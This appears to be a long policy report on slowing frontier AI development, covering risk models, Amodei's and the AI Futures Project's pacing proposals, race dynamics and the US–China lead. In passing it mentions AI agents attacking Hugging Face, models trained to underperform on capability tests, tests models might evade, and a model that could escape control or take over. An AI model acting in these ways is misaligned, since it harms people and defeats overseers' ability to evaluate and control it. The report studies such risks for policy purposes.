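|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of today's | 40 | 5.0% | 4.1% |
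| Half of today's | 20 | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Today's | 10 | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| Double | 5 | 8.5% | 1.0% |
| Four times | 2.5 | 16.3% | 1.3% |

In this example, the safest pace is where state risk and step risk are equal. Development should slow down if step risk is larger than state risk today, and speed up if it is smaller. Neither column recommends stopping. 2PM nevertheless concludes that slowing progress usually makes civilisational failure more likely, and that risk "is outrun". That doesn't follow, because the safest growth rate can be positive and still lower than the present one.

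The first column may be closer to the truth for AI. A reader of an early version of the theory in Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that if growth stopped, the danger might fall almost to zero because nobody would be inventing new threats. Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next century, 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war, support this objection because most of the AI risk he estimates comes from systems that nobody has built, while nuclear weapons already exist.

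Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that even a small yearly risk becomes a near certainty if it lasts forever. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation but a weak one against a temporary pause. At the 0.1% yearly risk they use, a ten-year pause would add about one percentage point of risk from sources other than AI. The pause would still lower total risk if it reduced AI risk by more than that, provided no other danger grew in the meantime.

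### What delay destroys

Some losses from delay are as permanent as the harms the delay is meant to prevent, but the models of learning treat losses from waiting as temporary. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, an industry that adopts ten years late misses ten years of extra output and then catches up completely. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's, a company held back this year can still reach the same level next year.

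Deaths are the clearest case of irreversible harm from waiting, and they are why Bostrom recommends fairly short delays. Keeping the choice open is of no use to people who die before a cure arrives. A planner can count those deaths as part of the yearly benefit lost to delay, but a calculation that counts only output will understate the harm of waiting.

A country or company can also lose its lead. Gan cites the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, which thinks the leading country's closest rival is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If the rival is less careful, the leader may lose its chance to influence how anyone builds the most dangerous systems, and time alone would not restore it.

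In the opening example, waiting was worth $2 billion more than adopting immediately. Suppose the year's delay also brought a one-in-20 chance of permanently losing a lead worth $60 billion. The expected loss of $3 billion would exceed the gain from waiting, so the country should adopt now. The planner has to compare two irreversible losses, and uncertainty about the technology's dangers is not enough to show which is larger.

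A government can keep more of the lead by delaying a system's release while letting the company keep improving it. Acemoglu and Lensman's delay works this way because it restricts use, not development. However, the company would lose sales, and the state risk from its unreleased models would remain.

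## Slowing frontier development and its price

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capability so that safety work can keep up. It differs from a halt because companies keep training better models, only more slowly. It also differs from a delayed release, which keeps a model from the public but lets the company use it to build a successor. Pacing slows work on the successor too. Its main drawback is that better models, and any cures and income they bring, arrive later.

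Amodei decided in 2026 that the industry should slow down, partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei proposed three steps:

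- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress.
- Democratic governments try to agree on rules with authoritarian ones.

Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so Amodei thinks governments may need to grant limited exemptions, according to NDTV Profit. He also proposes that once a model reaches a set capability level, its developer should have to show that the model has particular safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. Companies would use the extra time for better monitoring and isolation of models, alignment research, methods for seeing what happens inside models, and tests that are harder for models to evade.

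In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five principles. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers examine the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
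- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a much more capable new model to help develop later frontier models. Safety work is exempt, and an agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The law would cover only frontier companies, which would remain liable for harm they cause, and states could set stricter rules. Amodei gives no values for the capability thresholds, so nobody can yet estimate how much they would reduce growth.

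The loss from the waiting period is easier to estimate. During the wait, the company may sell the new model, and its staff and older models can continue research. The company loses only the research speed the new model would have added. That loss is small unless new models greatly speed up research, in which case the danger is also greater.

Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that legislators could write a risk-reporting requirement that a determined company could not game. He points out that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework for SB 53 and keeps another of its own. He also wants Amodei, who calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", to say whether he would still oppose one that bound every country. A treaty could address Amodei's objection if he is only worried that rivals would carry on, but not if he objects to delaying AI's benefits.

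### The AI Futures Project's four options

The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown. In July 2026 it called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A month later, its *How to pace the US frontier* described four ways for the United States to slow its own companies without waiting for a treaty. The table lists them with the paper's example values.

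| Option | Example value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves outside customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
| Computing floors | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | Safety research can also advance capabilities |
| Model lag | Companies may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago for AI research | Auditors have to decide which work counts as AI research |
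| Risk cap | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | Nobody can measure the risk directly |

Customers would get more computing power at first under the pause or the floors. A company that now gives them 45% of its computing power, as Gan assumes, would have to give them at least 70%. The drawback for customers would come later, because models would improve more slowly. The economic loss from the floors therefore depends on how much growth comes from wider use of existing models and how much needs better ones.

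IFP, a think tank, proposes a similar swap that would begin only if automated AI research passed a danger threshold. Companies would then have an incentive to move computing power and staff to work such as serving customers and developing applications. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof instead proposes capping the computing power that companies use for research and taxing what they use below the cap.

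The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish their safety research because regulators would struggle to tell it from capability research. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would be paying for results its competitors could use. But a company might also keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group therefore suggests starting with a minimum of about 5% for safety research and raising it if the rules work.

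The model lag may attract people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. If they are right, nine-month-old models will be almost as useful for research as new ones, so the rule will cost companies little. People who expect rapid self-improvement can support the same rule because they expect it to cause a long delay. Incident reporting also has supporters with different reasons for wanting it.

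#### What a 1% monthly cap allows

Under the risk cap, independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk, and the company would have to stay below the limit. It could do this by slowing down or by choosing safer designs and better monitoring. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be the best option if governments carried it out well, because it rewards companies for becoming safer and not only for slowing down.

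The group gives an example in which full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that a risk cap would lower the chance to about 40%, and calculates that this allows each of three companies a risk of roughly 1% per month. Over 18 months, these risks do add up to a 42% chance of catastrophe. But a cap that slows development also gives the risk more time to accumulate. If development took 30 months, the total could reach 60% without any company exceeding the cap. A monthly cap therefore also needs a limit on total risk.

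A risk of 1% a month is also very high by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure condition no more than once in a billion flight hours. Averaged over a month, a 1% risk is about 14,000 times that hourly rate.

A hostile government could press the assessors to punish a company it disliked, whereas computing floors apply equally to everyone. The AI Futures Project admits that this makes the cap less safe under such a government.

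Its members agree that the government should pace AI aggressively once a system can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some think starting now would clearly help, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good.

### Why a risk ceiling and a deadline can conflict

A regulator who slows companies down may want to promise both that the danger will stay below some level and that the delay will be too short for a rival to overtake them. Gan shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough.

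Nobody has measured that productivity. Gan's paper and his companion paper on computing power are unreviewed working papers, and their scenario relies on the AI Futures Project's guesses about risk and timing. Gan calls the magnitudes "judgments, not estimates". The papers illustrate how the tradeoff works, but they are not evidence that the danger is 75%.

The model runs from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. At each moment, the danger per month is

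(state risk + step risk) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger. The last model would have a state risk of 2.82 a month without any safety knowledge, which means about a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each.

Safety knowledge therefore has to cut the danger 57-fold, which takes about 5.8 halvings. With all computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, with 18 for development and 12 for the delay. Meeting both promises is impossible if safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as Gan assumes. At half the assumed productivity, the safety work alone would take more than 34 months.

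The AI Futures Project's example cap of 1% per company is stricter than Gan's ceiling. Using it in his formula gives the following minimums for people with different initial estimates of the danger.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Months of all-out safety research needed | Lowest productivity that could work, relative to Gan's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 19.3 | 64% |
| 25% | 12.6 | 42% |
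| 10% | 8.4 | 28% |

Even at a 10% risk, companies would need more than eight months of all-out safety research to stay under the cap. A smaller risk has to be halved fewer times, but each halving takes the same time.

#### Learn first, then replay

These minimums leave out the computing power that companies need to build the models. To show that a company could keep both promises, Gan describes a two-phase plan.

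For a year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and builds nothing more capable. It then follows its original full-speed development schedule, one year late. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so the company's supply quadruples during that year. Model development that would have taken half of its computing power now takes an eighth, leaving seven-eighths available for safety research.

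The plan meets Gan's ceiling and deadline if safety research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes. If it is between 57% and 69% as productive, he does not know whether any plan would work. At 69%, the plan carries an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% for full-speed development at the productivity he assumes.

Customers receive nothing for 30 months, a loss that Gan puts at 13% of the services they would have received over five years. That percentage looks modest because services grow so quickly in the model that most of their five-year value comes near the end. The loss is nearly 1.8 times what customers would have received in the first two years.

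Few companies could survive 30 months without customers, whose payments help buy the chips the plan relies on. Governments or very patient investors would have to pay for the chips instead. The plan also assumes that lessons from weak models still protect people from much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as capability rose, the plan would need safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes.

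#### Cheaper cuts in risk

Evidence that safety research is productive would greatly reduce the services customers lose under the plan. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the level Gan assumes, seven and a half months of safety research would be enough. Customers would get about 39% of computing power during the later development and lose 4.1% of services over five years.

The smaller sacrifice in Gan's second paper does not delay any model. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the starting risk is lower. Customers lose about two months of average services.

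| Policy, at Gan's assumed productivity | Delay | Share of five-year services lost | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | None | 75% |
| Customers give up some computing power for safety | None | about 0.4% | 51% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then replay | 7.5 months | 4.1% | 8% |
| 12 months of safety research, then replay with all spare computing power on safety | 12 months | 13% | 2% |

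The shares of services lost are only roughly comparable, because the two papers make different assumptions about customers' computing power after development ends. Still, giving up the first 0.4% of services lowers the risk by 24 percentage points, while giving up the last 9% lowers it by only six. All four rows are also based on the assumption that the danger ends when the last model is finished, which is optimistic if that model could later escape control.

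Taking the computing power from capability research instead delays better models, but it also gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each one arrives. Customers also wait longer for the computing power that research would free up when it finished. If customers could use all of that freed computing power immediately, taking computing power from research would reduce risk about a quarter less per unit of service lost than taking it from customers. If they could use none of it, taking computing power from research would reduce risk about a third more per unit of service lost. The two sources are equally good when customers can use 63.5% of all computing power after development ends.

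A stricter safety policy shifts the balance toward slowing research, because customers lose more with each further cut to their computing power.

#### Certain dates or certain risk

Under computing floors, the regulator knows roughly how long development will take but not how dangerous it will be. A risk cap keeps the danger below a limit, but the delay is uncertain because it depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, a cap that delays development by a year at the assumed productivity delays it by 25 months if safety research is half as productive, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

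Gan sets the floors so that development takes 30 months, with 7.7% of computing power left for capability research. His formula gives 33 months for the AI Futures Project's 5% share, which would exceed the one-year limit on delay. The group assumes that published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power, which would bring development time back down to about 28 months.

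Gan's floors would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing, because slower development prolongs state risk. He also tested the rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research might work. The floors lowered the chance of catastrophe under all ten, by 15 to 71 points. The cap's effect ranged from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise, so the cap, which is the AI Futures Project's ideal rule, was less dependable.

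The cap did worse in some versions because it slows development late, when the existing model is already dangerous. The AI Futures Project prefers a late slowdown because stronger AI can help with safety research, which is also Bostrom's reason for pausing near the end. Gan tested this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of development, and pausing at the beginning was still best. The best date moved to the ninth month only when he also assumed that half of the early knowledge becomes useless. Even then, waiting until the ninth month cut the remaining risk only from 30% to 27%. If his model is roughly right, a regulator who pauses early loses little even if a later pause would have been better.

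### Carlsmith's case for brakes

Gan asks what a regulator could promise if companies obeyed, while Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, asks whether anyone could make them slow down. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, wants governments and companies to be able to restrain development even if they never need to. He calls this "building the brakes".

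His basic argument is that developers need time to make each new level of AI safe. If they build a system capable of destroying humanity before then, people may not survive. AI systems can do much of the safety research, but they need time too. Someone who thinks this situation is realistic but opposes any ability to slow down has no plan for surviving it.

An opponent can answer that the situation is unrealistic, or that attempts to stop development would fail or cause worse harm. Carlsmith takes the practical objections seriously, but he thinks governments have some leverage because frontier AI needs large numbers of specialised chips from a narrow supply chain. Even if everyone stopped, safety research would have to continue, and somebody would have to decide when development could resume. An international body that approved new systems might need to see the trade secrets of every participating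 country.

Much of the preparation for a slowdown costs little. The AI Futures Project suggests choosing auditors in advance and practising checks on how companies use their computing power. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely could still accept these steps as insurance, because they preserve the option of slowing development without slowing anyone down now. A trial in which companies devote 20% of their computing power to safety costs far more. The ability to slow development also carries a risk, since a government could use it too early or against a company it wanted to hurt.

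### Objections to slowing down

The most direct objection is that people would lose cures and income. Amodei himself expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, a six-week industry-wide delay would have to lower extinction risk by about 0.009 percentage points to save lives on balance, counting only people now alive. If AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, the same delay would leave output about 0.9% lower in every later year while the fast growth lasted.

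A six-week delay would save lives on balance if it cut a 10% existential risk by only a thousandth, to about 9.99%, but it could still cost a lot of income. A delay by one company costs society much less but also protects people less, because rivals can supply similar models.

Carlsmith adds that a safe superintelligence might protect people from other dangers, so delaying it would leave them exposed for longer. He still believes a wiser civilisation would restrain AI development considerably.

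Another objection is that slowing AI concentrates power. Carlsmith fears that an international regime could put development in very few hands, or help authoritarian governments if democratic ones held back unwisely. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, raises the objection about domestic regulation in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He says that Amodei does not explain who would control the officials who could stop AI, and that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules to keep competitors out.

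Exempting small companies, as Amodei proposes, spares them compliance costs but doesn't remove the danger that large companies will shape the rules. A small company could grow enough for the rules to apply to it. Rules that leave officials less discretion, such as computing thresholds, reduce the danger of abuse, but they give companies less reason to make their systems safer.

Thresholds may also be impossible to enforce. A company could train a model to do badly on capability tests, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. Better algorithms are a harder problem, because researchers can develop them without enormous data centres and they make any hidden computing power more useful. If new algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a given model to a third each year, a hidden data centre with 1% of today's requirement could train that model after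 a little over four years. Limits on chips might therefore work for several years but not indefinitely.

A pause can also lead to very fast progress afterward if companies keep buying chips during it. In Gan's scenario, this helps: a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even if researchers learn nothing, because the company later passes through the dangerous levels faster. But he assumes that faster progress doesn't make each advance more dangerous. If it does, the pause could raise the risk instead.

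These objections are stronger against some measures than others. Choosing auditors doesn't delay any cures, and a 60-day wait before using a new model for research lets little computing power accumulate. All of the objections apply to a global halt lasting many years. Carlsmith wants people to try hard to build the ability to slow AI development, but he acknowledges that the tradeoffs could weigh against the forms of restraint available in practice.

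### What companies had done by December 2026

Anthropic made the most specific changes. It moved the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay and he would extend it if progress on safety and security was too slow. The company also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

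Anthropic also began waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at how short the wait was. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thought that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

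A simple calculation supports his complaint. If a new model would double the speed of research, the work done during a 14-day wait would take only seven days with the model, so each wait would delay the next model by a week. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of runaway improvement from a critical capability level. Over six generations, Anthropic's rule would add about six weeks, while a 60-to-90-day wait would add six to nine months. However, the shorter wait lets the company test the rule before deciding whether to extend it.

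*Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to slow development but kept releasing frontier models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it announced its pause on general releases. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and later restarted a large run.

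Google kept up its pace. Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to Amodei's proposals, counts four frontier Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei called his six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A few delays of that length would erase a company's lead, so one company's restraint is unlikely to slow the industry for long.

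Voluntary restraint is also easy to withdraw. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes a critic's complaint that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy had dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about the risks. Anthropic later delayed its next model anyway, but without a binding promise it could just as easily decide not to next time.

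Amodei wants a law partly because he does not trust companies to regulate themselves. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. 80,000 Hours thinks that after the Democrats' gains in November, an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding rules. Overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and 80,000 Hours fears that a bill weak enough to win that many votes would do little good.

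## When rivals will not slow down

A company that slows down achieves little if its competitors don't, and governments face the same problem with each other. Every country could be better off if all of them paused, but a country that paused alone could end up worse off than if it had raced.

### The payoff table

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) gives an example in which two countries each choose between pausing frontier development and advancing. Each country values its survival at 1 and full control of AI's strategic advantages at 4, and a catastrophe would destroy both. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A country that advances alone takes all the control, and otherwise the two share it equally.

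If both countries pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, but a country that advances alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

| | Country B pauses | Country B advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country A pauses | 2.5 each | 0.6 for A, 3.2 for B |
| Country A advances | 3.2 for A, 0.6 for B | 1.0 each |

A gets more by advancing whether it expects B to pause (3.2 against 2.5) or to advance (1.0 against 0.6). B is in the same position, so both advance and get 1.0, though a joint pause would give each of them 2.5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The joint pause would be a Pareto improvement on the race, but neither country can bring it about alone.

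A country might also prefer the race to a pause that everybody obeyed. Suppose A believes a race would give it 95% of the control and carry only a 20% risk. It expects 0.8 × (1 + 3.8) − 0.8 = 3.04 from racing, which is more than the 2.5 it expects from the pause. Better inspections would not persuade A to join a pause, because A isn't worried that B will cheat. B would have to offer A something else or convince A that the danger is greater.

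A higher estimate of the danger weakens the case for racing. The next table changes only the risks in Gan's example.

| Risk if one country advances | Risk if both do | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | Advance (3.2 against 2.5) | Advance (1.0 against 0.6) |
| 40% | 50% | Pause (2.5 against 2.2) | Advance (0.7 against 0.4) |
| 60% | 80% | Pause (2.5 against 1.2) | Pause (0.2 against −0.2) |

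With risks of 40% and 50%, each country will pause if it trusts the other to do so, and reassurance may be enough. With risks of 60% and 80%, a country should pause even if its rival races.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, also find that the outcome depends on how countries compare the gain from being first with the danger. If the danger is larger, countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is in nobody's interest because it makes nuclear conflict and other catastrophes more likely, and the winner might not gain a decisive advantage.

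Uncertainty is normally a reason to wait, yet the United States and China are speeding up investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan explains this by arguing that the catastrophe would hit both countries whoever caused it, so neither can protect itself by holding back. The argument is most convincing if a second racer adds little to the danger. In Gan's example, if the risk were 60% whether one country advanced or both did, a country facing a racing rival would get a payoff of 0.4 by advancing and 0.2 by pausing.

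### Races between companies

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman developed the best-known early model of an AI race. Abraham and colleagues call it a foundational framework for studying how teams' research ability, hostility to each other and uncertainty affect the precautions they take. They add that it leaves out why the teams invest in the race.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a company's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), while putting more into safety lowers the chance of doom but delays the system. When more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

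A much simpler example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a company's chance of winning is proportional to its spending on speed, and a winner that spends 20% of its resources on speed has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The winner gains 1 if its system is safe, every company loses 1 if there is a catastrophe, and delay does not reduce anyone's payoff. The table shows what each company does if it expects the others to do the same.

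| Companies | Share spent on speed | Each company's expected gain | Share spent on speed if the prize doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 31% |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 | 35% |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 | 38% |

A larger prize and more competitors therefore each make these companies spend less on safety. With five companies, each expects to lose 0.14, but a company that stopped competing would expect to lose 0.29, because the other four could still cause a catastrophe.

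Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar threshold in their full model, a number of companies above which firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), an article from her university, that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could be why some executives warn about AI while building it. The race also gives them a selfish reason to want regulation, since a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to cut safety spending.

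The researchers compare four ways to make the race safer:

- Fewer companies would spend less on speed, but control of AI would also be in fewer hands.
- Limits on computing power and other resources can help or hurt. With few companies, more resources can improve safety because each can afford safety work as well as speed. Above the critical number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous, so limits could help.
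- A company that credibly commits to moving slowly should lead its rivals to slow down too.
- A cautious public project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private companies to be more careful.

#### Antitrust and promises to pause

If the five companies in the example agreed to spend only 10% on speed, each would expect to gain 0.08 instead of losing 0.14. But a company that secretly went back to 20% would expect to gain 0.13, so the agreement would need enforcement.

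An agreement among competitors to delay better products might also be illegal. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and this kind of agreement is an obvious target. Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for the engineers' ban on competitive bidding.

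Sharing test methods restrains competition much less than agreeing to limit the speed of AI development. A law that sets the limit avoids most of the antitrust problem, because each company is obeying the government rather than an agreement with its competitors. The limited antitrust exemption that Amodei wants would let companies act before such a law exists, but it would also let a few large firms decide together how fast they all develop AI.

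A company can promise on its own to pause without breaking antitrust law. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did, but dropped that pledge in February 2026. The payoff table shows why such a promise is hard to keep, since a country that pauses alone gets the lowest payoff. A company that promises to pause only if its rivals do loses less when they refuse.

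The withdrawal also showed that the pledge was never the kind of commitment Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have in mind, because the company could cancel it by rewriting its own policy. Rivals have little reason to slow down in response to such a promise. They would have more reason if a contract penalized breaking it or a regulator had the power to enforce it.

### How far behind China is

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, asked what would happen to Chinese AI if American companies slowed down. It estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work.

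The first estimate relies mainly on Epoch AI's comparison of public release dates. ChinaTalk's analyst thinks the true lead is about two months longer, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

The second is less direct. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, which should give them a lead of about 13 months if past trends hold. IFP estimates that Chinese labs close about half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Its evidence includes DeepSeek's published experiments, but such evidence is scarce.

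ChinaTalk calls the wider advantage of following "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. A lab that is a few months behind can copy proven methods, buy older training data cheaply, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that following gains a lab more than the 6.5 months IFP attributes to distillation.

#### Two ways to slow down

In ChinaTalk's first scenario, the United States limits its companies' computing power or their use of AI to automate research. Each step up in capability needs several times as much computing power as the last, so companies can give up a large share of it and lose a smaller share of their lead. If a 16-fold advantage gives them a 13-month lead, each halving shortens that lead by about three and a quarter months. Companies that gave up three-quarters of their computing power would still have four times as much as their Chinese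 rivals, and a lead of 6.5 months before drafting. ChinaTalk concludes that companies would lose "a chunk" of their lead under such limits, but probably not all of it. The halving rule doesn't cover a ban on automated research, which could shorten the lead much more if that research is about to speed up greatly.

In the second scenario, companies keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. Suppose drafting gains Chinese labs six months, and American companies hold each model back for six months longer. Chinese labs then wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap between the two countries' public models changes little and the gap between their best models may grow. ChinaTalk expects the delay to hurt American companies' revenue but doubts that all the lost sales would go to Chinese labs. Delaying releases would leave the danger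 from unreleased models in place.

Both scenarios depend on how much Chinese labs learn from American models, and that may be changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences work, they would already have widened the American lead, and holding models back would deprive Chinese labs of little more.

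Coding ability is harder to protect from copying. A company can hide a model's reasoning, but customers still see the files it edits and the tests it runs, and Chinese labs can train on those. According to ChinaTalk, coding is the skill in which China has gained most by following the leading labs, and it is also the most useful skill for automating AI research.

### The case that slowing gives the lead away

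Many people think that if America slowed down, China would keep its present speed and eventually take over. *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024) quotes Aschenbrenner's warning that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first". Someone who believes this has reason to refuse even a measure that would shorten America's lead by only a few months, because estimates of the lead could be wrong by that much.

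Some recent evidence suggests the American lead over China is thin. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a co-founder of the Chinese lab Z.ai predicted in June 2026 that China would match Claude Mythos by the end of the year. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* finds that a recent batch of Chinese models came within a few percent of the leading American ones. It argues from this that AI models are becoming interchangeable commodities, which makes it less likely that one country will win everything. A close race makes the lead easier to lose, but it may also make a small lead less valuable.

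Gan makes a different argument against slowing alone. He says a rule that makes American companies safer can make the world more dangerous. In his simulation, China is six months behind and racing, and both countries' systems are dangerous until one country reaches AI that outperforms top human experts.

| American policy while the rival races | Chance of a global catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% |
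| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% |
| Using only older models for AI research | 87% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% |
| 12-month pause at the start, with safety research | 29% |

The ceiling and the restriction to older models lower the risk from America's own systems. But they slow development late, which gives the rival time to catch up and run equally powerful systems with less safety research behind them. Slowing early or steadily works much better. The 12-month pause would bring the risk to 27% if the rival joined. It does almost as well if America pauses alone, but that uses up America's whole lead.

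These results depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for instance by stopping the other's programme. If each country's development stays dangerous until it finishes its own programme, even a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, compared with 7% under the original assumption. Gan's figures for how fast the rival catches up also start from the AI Futures Project's guesses, so they don't independently confirm ChinaTalk's.

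The argument about the lead is weak against rules that slow companies only slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists what campaigners mostly wanted in late 2025, including published safety policies, tests for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers. If such rules took 1% of a company's research computing power, the company would lose about a day and a half by the halving rule.

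Protecting the lead can also make it safer for the leader to slow down. In Gan's simulation, halving how fast the follower learns from the leader adds almost three months to the time the follower needs to catch up. If the leader then pauses for as long as it safely can, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly what chip controls aim to do, adds 1.3 months and lowers the chance to 24%.

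Racing has its own dangers. Brakel argues that China or Russia might attack first if they thought the United States was about to gain a decisive military advantage. Brundage and Werner (2025) add in *America First Meets Safety First* that China could build enormous data centres much faster than America if its leaders saw American AI as a threat to their rule.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

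Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Brakel notes that Biden and Xi had already agreed to open a channel on AI in November 2023.

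According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to use the new talks to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology.

Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. The new rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to countries such as Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil, so that Chinese companies cannot use them through data centres there, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

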